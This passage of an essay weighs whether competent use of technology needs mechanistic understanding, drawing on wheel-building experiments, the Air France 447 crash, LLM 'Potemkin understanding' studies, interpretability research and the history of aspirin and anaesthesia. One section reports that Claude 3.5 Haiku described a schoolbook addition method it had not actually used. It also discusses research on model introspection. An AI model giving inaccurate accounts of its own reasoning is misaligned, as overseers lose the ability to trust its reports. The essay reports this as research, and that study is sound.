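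Students in another 14 chains could also pass on a short written theory, but their wheels did not improve faster. Those who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors tended to understand that factor better and the other worse. They also tried a narrower range of wheels, so they had less chance to discover what the theory left out.

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a team in Lyon doubted the test because "no difference" was never the correct answer. Students who assumed all three answers were equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time and been wrong each time.

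This would lower the scores at every position in the chain. If everyone wasted a third of their answers in this way, a real rise of 1.5 points would show up as a rise of 1, so the flaw could shrink an improvement but not hide it completely. The short test and small groups are a stronger reason for doubt. The results in Lille were compatible with a rise of up to a quarter of a point from each student to the next.

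Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, repeated the experiment with two longer tests, each with 24 questions and without a "no difference" option, and added a control group who had never worked with the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

A third study, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024), tested the question again in Gothenburg with 90 participants in 18 chains. Its test used the original ten pairs of wheels, without the "no difference" option. Wheel speeds rose again, but test scores rose only slightly, and people who scored well did not build faster wheels.

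But Högberg and colleagues also graded participants' written theories from 0 to 4. Over the first four participants, the scores rose by about 0.4 points from each participant to the next, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong thing, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

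This is a fair criticism of the test, but the written theories are a flawed measure too. Everyone after the first person in a chain had read the previous person's theory, so a good theory could have spread by copying, just as a good wheel could. Someone can write "keep the weights near the middle" with no more idea of why it works than Pritchard's boy has of the wiring. The analysis also left out the fifth participants, whose theories were worse. Högberg and colleagues attribute the worse theories to low motivation, because these participants knew that nobody would read what they wrote.

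Researchers still disagree about what the wheel experiment shows. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* still reports that technology can improve without accurate causal understanding, while *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* describes a further experiment and sides with Lyon. Olivier Morin, who wasn't involved in the original study, sensibly pointed out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that an imperfect understanding of causes is still some understanding, and that the students had avoided obviously bad arrangements.

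Even if the Lille result is right, it applies to a device that stayed the same and gave people an exact score within moments. Suppose the experimenter had first turned the wheel halfway round, so that the top spoke was at the bottom. Anyone who copied the winning arrangement spoke by spoke would have put the heavy side at the bottom, and the wheel might not have rolled. Someone who knew why the top weight mattered would have moved the weights to the spokes that were now on top. In Lille and Gothenburg everyone started with the wheel in the same position, so the experiments did not test whether participants could do this.

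### Air France Flight 447

Airline pilots sometimes face such a change with no chance to try again. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents, published the official account, *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009*, in 2012.

According to the findings quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law. The captain had left the cockpit, so two copilots were at the controls, and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" followed.

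An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. In the A330's normal mode, computers stop a pilot from raising the nose far enough to cause a stall. In another mode, called alternate law, they don't give the same protection, so a control movement that was safe a minute earlier may no longer be safe. Knowing this difference is the kind of mechanistic knowledge that helped in Kieras's experiment, because it connects the controls to their effects.

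The accident is good evidence that people who are competent in routine conditions may fail when conditions change, so Queloz and Beckmann's airline passenger is right to want more than a record of easy flights. It is much weaker evidence that the pilots lacked mechanistic knowledge, or that more of it would have saved them. Pilots learn about stalls in training, so the copilots may have known everything they needed but failed to apply it while alarmed, confused by their instruments and out of practice at flying by hand at high altitude. Most of the people who had learned Kieras and Bovair's diagram failed to apply it when the phasers were broken, even though their task was only to make a light flash. A single accident also provides no comparison with pilots who knew more and faced the same failure.

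### How much competent use reveals

We can use Kieras and Bovair's results to estimate how strongly competent use suggests that someone knows the mechanism. As with Lawson's drawings, Bayes' rule gives a multiplier for the odds that the person knows it. Here, the multiplier is the percentage of people with the diagram who did something divided by the percentage of people without it who did. The table uses results from a week after training, from only 18 people with the diagram and 19 without, so the multipliers are rough.

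| What the participant does | With diagram | Without | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates a working panel correctly | 98% | 91% | 1.1 |
| Deals correctly with a fault they were trained on | 59% | 51% | 1.2 |
| Takes a short cut nobody taught them | 48% | 16% | 3 |

Operating the panel correctly is almost no evidence that someone knows what is inside it. Handling a fault is hardly better evidence if they have learned what to do about it. Finding the short cut is stronger evidence because they had to come up with it themselves. Critics are therefore right that routine competence doesn't show mechanistic understanding, but this is as true of drivers as it is of machines.

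Knowing the mechanism seems to help most when people meet an unfamiliar fault, carry a skill over to a changed device or redesign something, provided it tells them which of their possible actions will work. The evidence is mixed. People without the diagram soon caught up, the wheels in Lille got faster anyway, and Bill would have saved more fuel at night than a man with a better theory. In the first two cases, people could make mistakes safely and learned the result at once. Bill was doing something that generations of householders had already found to work. Knowing the mechanism helps someone more when they have no such experience to draw on and can't safely experiment.

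A test of whether someone understands a mechanism should therefore use a problem that is new to the person being tested. Such a problem is fairly easy to find for a refrigerator owner, who has probably seen only two or three faults, but harder to find for a language model, whose training data may include the repair manual.

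## Whether language models succeed and fail as people do

The parity argument would be weaker if people and language models were ignorant in different ways. Someone can ride a bicycle for years without knowing where its chain goes. A language model has never ridden one but can describe the chain in detail. If it turned out to be useless at helping someone put the chain back on, it would have the opposite problem from the rider.

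Two probabilities keep these problems apart:

$$P(\text{can't explain}\mid\text{can use})\qquad\qquad P(\text{can't apply}\mid\text{can explain})$$

Many people can ride a bicycle but can't explain how one works, if drawing a workable bicycle counts as explaining it. About 44% of the non-experts in Lawson's study failed to draw one, though nearly all of them could presumably ride. Critics of language models think that models often explain a concept correctly and then fail to apply it, and that people rarely do this. If so, a good explanation from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same explanation from a person.

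### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the second probability in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly façades with nothing behind them. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but when the researchers asked it to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. They then asked whether the word rhymed, and it correctly answered no.

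They start from the question of why exams work on people. People tend to misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs to check only a few answers. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a *keystone* if nobody with a human misunderstanding could get them all right, and if no smaller set would do. Let $f$ be someone's interpretation of a concept, which labels every possible definition or example as valid or invalid, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if, for a keystone $S$,

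$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for every } x\in S,\quad\text{but}\quad f\neq f^*$$

They took a correct definition as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, generate new ones, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

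| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven | 28 | 40 | 40 |

The paper's own figures for classifying are twice as high, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled them so that 1 means no better than guessing between two answers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. But the post halves the figures for all three tasks, although only those for classifying had been doubled, so it makes the models look better at generating and editing than they were.

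The post's complaint that there is no human baseline is more serious. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they don't report how often people who can define a concept fail to use it. Students do memorise definitions to pass exams. Kieras and Bovair's experiment with the starship control panel gives some idea of how large the gap between knowing and using can be in people. Participants who had passed a test on the panel's diagram still mishandled 41% of the faults a week later.

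That 41% is almost the same as the models' error rate for generating and editing. The tasks are too different for the match to mean much, but the result shows that people's rate can be far from zero. Mancoridis and colleagues could answer that the diagram test wasn't a keystone, since by definition a person who gets a keystone right has understood, but then a correct definition of a haiku might not be a keystone either.

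In a further analysis, a model had to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. It then counted as understanding the concept only if it got ten more questions right. Adding the classification requirement helped only modestly. But ten in a row is a strict standard, because someone who gets 95% of questions right will manage it only $0.95^{10}\approx 60\%$ of the time.

Some of the mistakes may also come from demands of the task that have little to do with the concept. A model that learned from text has never heard two words rhyme, so it could know what an ABAB rhyme scheme is and still choose bad rhymes, like a person writing poetry in a foreign language. This doesn't explain the mistakes in game theory.

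### Disagreeing with one's own answers

Consistent misunderstandings would be easier to allow for than erratic ones. To test which kind the models had, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example of a concept, or for something that wasn't an example, and then asked it in a separate conversation whether the concept applied to its answer. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%. o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time.

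Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a similar 2024 finding that GPT-4 and other models often couldn't answer questions about AI-generated text and images. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, called this a paradox, because people have to understand something before they can generate correct text about it. Pritchard's boy is an exception, since he can correctly tell his teacher that faulty wiring caused the fire.

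In another test, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write and answer new questions, then grade the answers. One question was about two people, where one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. The model answered that they were third cousins, then disagreed with that answer when grading it. The answer was right, because the brothers' parents were great-great-grandparents of both people, and people who share great-great-grandparents are third cousins. Many people who know what a cousin is would have to draw a family tree to check this.

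Across nine models, the grader's verdict was wrong or inconsistent about 31% of the time. Reasoning models had been much more consistent about their own examples, but they did no better here, perhaps because they wrote themselves harder questions.

### Whether the gap persists

All the models in these tests date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) made a stronger claim, meant to hold for later models too. It argued that because of how language models are built, they can explain principles perfectly but can't reliably apply them. This would reverse Dennett's order, in which competence comes first and comprehension grows out of it.

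The general claim that language models can define concepts but not apply them is less plausible now than when it was made. Keller and Eisenmann note that models performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants there have to construct long proofs and get no points for reciting a definition, so a model that performs at this level is certainly applying some concepts.

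A narrower gap persists between recognising what a character knows and using that knowledge. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models do each. In a story like those in SimpleToM, one of its sets of questions, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy and walks to the till. The model is asked whether she knows about the mould, and whether she will pay for the crisps or complain about them. A Llama model correctly answered 99.4% of questions about what a character knows, but 27.5% of questions about what a character would do and whether it was reasonable.

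Since these questions have two possible answers, guessing would have scored about 50%. The model was therefore making a systematic mistake, perhaps predicting what someone who knew about the mould would do. Young children make a similar mistake in tests of false belief, but they usually also fail to say what the character knows.

The gap between recognising and applying depended heavily on the test. On SimpleToM it ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across models. On a second set of questions it was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model did 7 points better at applying than at recognising. Interventions such as asking for step-by-step reasoning closed part of the gap, which is evidence against a fixed limit on what the models can do.

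### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Language models are trained on so much text that it's hard to tell what they have worked out from what they have memorised. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a model with the same kind of architecture on 10 million simulated solar systems instead of text. Each solar system was a sequence of planets' positions, and the model learned to predict where the planets would go next.

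The model became extremely accurate, even for solar systems it hadn't seen. Johannes Kepler had also predicted orbits well, by fitting them to ellipses, but it took Isaac Newton to explain them with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance $r$ between them:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

If the distance between two bodies doubles, the gravitational force between them falls to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues tested whether their model had learned anything equivalent. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, trained it a little further, and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. A simple method that started from the planets' true states did well with the same 1%, so the task was possible.

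They then trained the model on forces in thousands of solar systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Given predictions from the simple method, the program found Newton's law every time. Given the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas. One was

$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

This formula doesn't contain the distance, so the pull on a planet would be the same wherever it was. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But a program fitting a short formula to bad predictions may well return a different formula for each sample, even if the model used none. It is safer to conclude that the model predicted orbits without learning anything that let it predict forces.

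They found something similar with the board game Othello. Models that had learned to predict legal moves were then trained to reconstruct the board. They often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. The models seem to have kept what they needed for their task and lost the rest, much as a driver may know everything about a car that matters for driving. They had still learned something useful. On a new task, judging which side had more pieces, one such model reached 96% accuracy after further training, compared with 75% for an identical network without the earlier Othello training.

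### Kepler's model and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model failed for reasons that are easy to fix. Vafa and colleagues had divided space into 7,000 bins in each direction and given every bin its own arbitrary code, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't work out the distances it needed to calculate forces.

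Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many earlier positions the model could see. Newton's laws need only two, because over a short time $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r_{\text{next}}\approx 2\,\vec r_{\text{now}}-\vec r_{\text{before}}+\vec a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms keep the planet moving in a straight line, and the acceleration $\vec a$, which comes from the force, bends its path towards the sun. The researchers then scored how accurately they could read the force, or the dimensions of the ellipse, from the network's internal activity, with 1 being perfect.

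| Positions the model could see | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network came to represent forces, as Newton did, when it was given a short stretch of past data, and ellipses, as Kepler did, when it was given a long one. Representing ellipses made its predictions more accurate, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Similarly, Kempton's householders saved fuel because of their wrong theory of the thermostat.

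The difference would matter if, for example, a sun suddenly lost half its mass. Newton's law shows that a planet on a circular orbit would escape, but an ellipse fitted to its past positions would predict that it keeps orbiting. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force-based model could cope with situations unlike its training, but that is speculation. Being able to read a force from a network's activity also doesn't prove that the network uses it.

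Together, these papers show that a network trained to predict can find the underlying mechanism, but that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee it has done so. Most people could watch orbits for a lifetime without discovering an inverse-square law, but neither paper compares the networks with people.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had certainly been trained on text about Newton. Each received 450 positions of a planet, ten of them labelled with a number, and had to supply the number for every position. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. The models mostly did badly, but they first had to guess that Newton's law was relevant and then write out hundreds of small decimals, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't apply the law when asked to. All three models are also more than a year old.

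### Bicycles, pulleys and toasters

The best-known device test for language models began as a joke. Willison, a software developer, asked 16 models in October 2024 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle (*Pelicans on a bicycle*, 2024). The models had to write the drawing as code that specifies each shape and its position. He chose the subject partly because he doubted that any such drawing existed for models to copy. One early attempt was just two circles joined by a triangle.

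Models have since improved. In July 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had drawn a bicycle of "the correct shape", and in November called the frame drawn by the cheaper Muse Ember "OK". In another of Willison's tests, Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, drew spokes, a chain and a correct frame, though the handlebars were slightly detached. A bicycle like that might well pass Lawson's scoring.

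This is informal evidence. One person looked at the drawings, mostly to judge the pelican, and the test is now so famous that developers could have trained models for it. But it does make obsolete the old argument that models can't understand bicycles because they can't draw one. A better test would ask for a bicycle that few people have drawn, such as one with the pedals behind the back wheel, and check whether the chain still connects the pedals to the wheel.

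*LLM world models are mental* (2025) tested models on pulleys, which psychologists have long used to study how people reason about machines. If $n$ stretches of rope hold up a load of weight $W$, then, ignoring friction, the force needed to lift it is

$$F=\frac{W}{n}$$

A pulley fixed to the ceiling changes the direction of the pull but doesn't add a supporting rope, so someone who counts pulleys will often misjudge a system's mechanical advantage. The models estimated mechanical advantage only slightly better than chance, and their estimates rose with the number of pulleys, as if they were counting them. They could usually tell a working system from a jumble of parts, but they did no better than guessing when the alternative was a neatly connected system that transferred no force to the load.

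That resembles the mistake of Lawson's participants who drew the chain around both wheels, which looked connected, without checking whether it could work. The results are from mid-2025 and may not hold for current models, but the last comparison is a very good test because the answer can't be inferred from the parts alone.

*MechReasoner* (2026) generalises this kind of test. It gives a model a description of a mechanism and asks whether a claim must be true in every way the mechanism could behave, including when some information is missing. Some of its mechanisms combine electricity and heat, as a toaster does. The resistance $R$ of a toaster's wire rises as it warms, so at a fixed voltage $V$ the power falls:

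$$P=\frac{V^2}{R}$$

A question in this style might ask whether a hotter wire must draw more power. Someone going by the look of a glowing toaster might say yes, but the correct answer is no. A program works out which claims follow from each mechanism, so the benchmark can show whether a model reasons from the mechanism or gives a merely plausible answer about toasters.

### Working out an unfamiliar system

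In Kieras and Bovair's study, participants without a diagram had to work out how to use the control panel by pressing things. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts AI systems in much the same position, using simple environments, like small video games, that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. The score depends partly on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so a system that tries everything until something works scores poorly.

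*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that when the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. This looked like strong evidence of a difference between people and machines, because the models had read far more than any of the people but couldn't learn to operate an unfamiliar device.

Eight months later, the difference had mostly disappeared. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he quoted the ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which were 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

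The March result is out of date as evidence that models can't handle the unfamiliar. Astra's two scores differed by 30 points although the model was the same both times, so its performance depended on the software around it. On Millière and Rathkopf's view, the higher score would reflect competence that the standard setup concealed.

The result supports the view that using a tool competently is a way of understanding it, at least if that view applies to machines. A player who wins efficiently has probably learned to predict what each control will do, which is de Jong and De Haro's test. Winning doesn't show that the player could explain the rules or say what would happen if one changed. Researchers could ask both people and models to do both after a game.

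### Three kinds of understanding inside a model

A model's behaviour doesn't always show whether it has worked something out or remembered it, so some researchers examine its internal workings. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz organise these researchers' findings into three tiers. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and a model at each tier connects more than a model at the tier below.

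The first is *conceptual* understanding, which connects the different ways one thing can appear. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge whether it was named, described as "the colored bridge in SF", mentioned in another language or shown in a photograph. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge, so the pattern affects what the model does rather than just accompanying it. Another such pattern, for eyes, responds to the colon in ":)" and to code that draws eyes, which may be relevant to drawing pelicans.

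*State-of-the-world* understanding connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. One of Beckmann and Queloz's examples is a model that links its concept of Michael Jordan to its concept of a basketball player, instead of just predicting that the words are likely to occur together. An example of tracking is a model trained on lists of Othello moves. Researchers have found that such a model can keep an internal record of which pieces are where, and that editing the record changes the moves it predicts. Vafa and colleagues' result suggests that such a record may be incomplete, or that the model may not use it for new tasks.

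The highest tier is *principled* understanding, in which a compact rule replaces many separate facts. The clearest example comes from small networks that learned to add as on a clock face. At first they memorised the sums in their training data and failed on others. Much later, they suddenly began to get new sums right, an effect that one researcher discovered after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took such a network apart and found that it treated numbers as angles and combined them using a rule from trigonometry:

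$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is an angle of 270 degrees and 5 is 150. They add up to 420, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. Nobody had programmed the network to use angles. Hardly anyone adds hours this way, but rejecting the method for that reason would show the bias against unfamiliar mechanisms that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

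The tiers make the comparison with Pritchard's boy more precise. The boy knows that the wiring caused the fire, but not the principle connecting wiring to fires. A language model may have a principle for one subject and only isolated facts for another. Beckmann and Queloz stress that a single model also contains cruder mechanisms, such as memorised passages, alongside the better ones. So we need to know which mechanism produced a particular answer, not just which tier the model has reached. The same is true of people, most of whom remember that 7 times 8 is 56 but have to work out 17 times 8.

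### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer immediately. They found two processes running in parallel.

1. One estimates the size of the answer. Suppose it comes out at about 92.
2. The other works out only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5.
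3. The model combines them. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is correct.

This works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, because different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. The part that handles 6 and 9 also became active in text with no written sum, such as a citation where the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume number. That is evidence that the model has a reusable skill rather than a memorised answer, though the skill is a patchwork of shortcuts compared with the rule for angles.

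When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which wasn't the method it had used. According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations but had to find its own way to do it. Critics could call this a perfect case of producing the right words without the understanding behind them.

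People also sometimes leave out a real influence when they explain their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it had affected them, nearly all said it hadn't.

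In another study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. The solution was to swing one of them like a pendulum. Many people solved the problem soon after the experimenter walked past, brushed a cord and set it swinging, but fewer than a third said this had helped. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it. Observers who had only heard about a situation tended to suggest the same reasons as the people in it.

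The parallel with the model is close, but it doesn't cover every kind of thinking. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report accurately on steps they are paying attention to. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper can correctly report carrying the 1, but not how "15" came to mind when they saw 6 and 9. A model that writes out its working before answering may also carry the 1, because it uses what it has written to produce the next step. The fair comparison for the experiment with Haiku is therefore a person who answers immediately and then has to justify the answer.

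More recent work suggests that models' reports about themselves are not always invented. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by inserting the pattern for a concept, such as shouting, into a model's internal activity and asking whether the model noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It could do this before it had written anything related to the concept, so it wasn't inferring the concept from its own text.

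But *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) describes a case where the reports fail. People who have a word on the tip of their tongue can't produce it but would recognise it at once. The study found that models tested in English can also fail to produce a word from its definition and then pick it out of four options, but that their reports of having a word on the tip of their tongue miss these cases. The study acknowledges that recognition is weak evidence that a model knows a word, since a clear definition may allow it to pick the right option without having stored the word.

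Misdescribing how they think doesn't show that machines lack understanding, since that standard would exclude the shoppers too. But this is also no reason to accept a model's account of its own reasoning.

### A test that would separate the positions

Most of these studies tested only machines, but *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and models the same questions about everyday causes, such as how objects change position or state. It argues that both rely on shared mechanisms. A similar comparison for devices would need a device that nobody could have read about, such as the starship panel with new wiring.

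People and models would study the same diagram and rate how well they understood the device before and after explaining it, with control groups like those that Meyers and colleagues used. Each model would give its ratings in separate conversations so that it couldn't repeat the first one. People and models would then operate the device, diagnose a new fault and predict the effects of rewiring the device. Among those that had explained the device correctly, researchers could compare how often people and models failed to apply the explanation.

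| Result | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| Models fail about as often as people, and on similar problems | Machines should meet the same standard as people |
| Models explain badly but operate the device well and foresee what it will do | Being able to use a tool is a way of understanding it |
| People and models both do badly alone but well when they can question an expert | Understanding belongs to communities |
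| Models explain as well as people but fail far more often once the device changes | People understand in a way machines do not |

The last result would support only some of the people who hold that view. It would suggest that models have the shallow kind of understanding that Casto and colleagues describe. No score would change the mind of someone who thinks, like Bourget, that grasping is a conscious experience.

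Even a simpler study would help. Mancoridis and colleagues have published their questions, so anyone could test how many people who can define a haiku can also recognise one.

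## Technologies that no expert fully understands

Most people who take aspirin for a headache don't know how it works, and nobody did until 1971. This is a problem for the view that understanding belongs to communities, which assumes that somebody knows what the user doesn't. Similarly, nobody in 1917 could explain how ether makes a surgical patient unconscious, though Weber told an audience that year that modern people believe they could find out how things work whenever they liked.

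### Used first and explained later

| Technology | In use from | What nobody could explain at first | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712 | What limits the work it gets from heat | 1824–1851 |
| General anaesthesia | 1846 | How it causes unconsciousness | Still incomplete |
| Aspirin | 1899 | How it relieves pain | 1971 |

The steam engine is a weaker example than it looks, because its makers knew the mechanism well. In Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. James Watt saw that cooling and reheating the cylinder wasted steam, and patented a separate condenser in 1769. But neither man knew how much work an engine could possibly get from its heat. Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 that the limit depends only on the temperatures the engine works between, and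 by 1851 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson had made this part of thermodynamics. In modern terms, the largest possible share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

$$\eta_{\max}=1-\frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, that is $1-293/373$, or about 21%. Newcomen's engines managed less than 1%. Engineers had plenty of room to improve them by trial and error, as the students in Lille did with their wheels.

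When Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, it knew little about how the drug worked. In 1971 John Vane reported that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins. These substances contribute to pain and inflammation in injured tissue, but they also protect the lining of the stomach, so blocking them can both relieve a sore knee and make the stomach bleed. Doctors had noticed both effects before Vane's report. By 1950 Lawrence Craven, a family doctor in California, was recommending aspirin to prevent heart attacks, because he had seen that patients who chewed aspirin gum after a tonsil operation bled more.

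Researchers still had to learn from experience after they knew the mechanism. Chemists used that knowledge to develop rofecoxib, a painkiller that was easier on the stomach, but Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

General anaesthesia spread after William Morton demonstrated ether in Boston in October 1846. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that anaesthetics which dissolve more readily in oil work at lower doses. If $P$ is the pressure of a gas that stops half of patients from moving when a surgeon cuts, and $\lambda$ measures how well the gas dissolves in oil, then roughly

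$$P\times\lambda\approx\text{constant}$$

Researchers still disagree about how general anaesthetics remove consciousness. The pressure at which an anaesthetic gas works falls roughly in proportion to how well the gas dissolves in oil. Nitrous oxide needs about 1.04 atmospheres and halothane only 0.0075, but halothane is about 160 times as soluble in oil. For decades this seemed to show that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Then in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb found the same pattern in a protein that contained no fat. The rule predicts doses well, but it can't be used to tell where the drugs act. Researchers have since identified several proteins that anaesthetics affect, but not an agreed explanation for the loss of consciousness. Anaesthetists manage without one by monitoring each patient's breathing, pulse and blood pressure and adjusting the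 dose.

### Scattered knowledge and missing knowledge

Sometimes every part of a system has an expert, but nobody grasps the whole. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using automatic rules to price a textbook called *The Making of a Fly*. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each rule makes sense by itself. Together they multiplied the price, every time both ran, by

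$$0.9983\times1.270589\approx1.268$$

At that rate the price of a $100 book passes $1 million after 39 rounds, and the price of this one eventually passed $23 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out both rules by watching the prices for a few days.

The community view works well when the knowledge needed for an explanation is spread among several people. Together, the sellers knew everything needed to explain the price, and someone only had to combine it. But pooling the knowledge of all the doctors and chemists of 1846 would not have explained ether, because none of them knew the missing part of the explanation.

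This limits how far the community view can explain a user's understanding. Someone who said in 1950 that a doctor understood aspirin can't have been crediting pharmacologists with knowing its mechanism, since none of them did. The doctor knew what aspirin was for, how much to give and what it might do to the stomach. If that knowledge justified saying the doctor understood aspirin, then the claim rested on functional understanding, as people who think that using a tool is a way of understanding it would expect.

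People may not realise that no expert fully understands a technology they use. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes an "illusion of explanatory completeness", in which people who know that they don't understand something assume that the best experts do. One of its examples is the bicycle. Lawson's participants didn't know where the chain goes, but even designers struggle to explain in depth why a moving bicycle stays upright. Aeroplane wings are a more doubtful example. Some engineers say they do understand wings, and point to the equations of fluid dynamics. The essay replies that having equations isn't the same as deep understanding, and that manufacturers still test wings in wind tunnels. But manufacturers might run these tests only because the equations are hard to solve accurately for a whole aircraft, so the tests don't show that engineers are missing a principle.

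### What AI developers know

Developers of language models know a great deal about how they make them. They choose the architecture, which is the arrangement of the network's layers and connections. They choose the training data and the procedure that adjusts the weights. In its simplest form, that procedure changes each weight $w$ by

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

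Here $L$ measures how badly the network predicted the training text, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The fraction is the rate at which the error changes as the weight increases, so each step moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. Developers know this rule exactly, and they can read every weight it produces.

AI developers understand the training process, but they don't know in any detail what the finished weights compute. The forum post *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* distinguishes between the training process and the algorithms that a network learns from it. Researchers had to reverse-engineer even small networks that had learned clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, before anyone knew that the networks were using angles.

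The computer scientist Robin Hill argues in *Bigger than a Blackbox* that deep learning is not mysterious, because we know exactly how it works and just can't fit the results into familiar concepts. A network that recognises dogs need not have any part that corresponds to a wet nose. People, too, may recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head without being able to say so.

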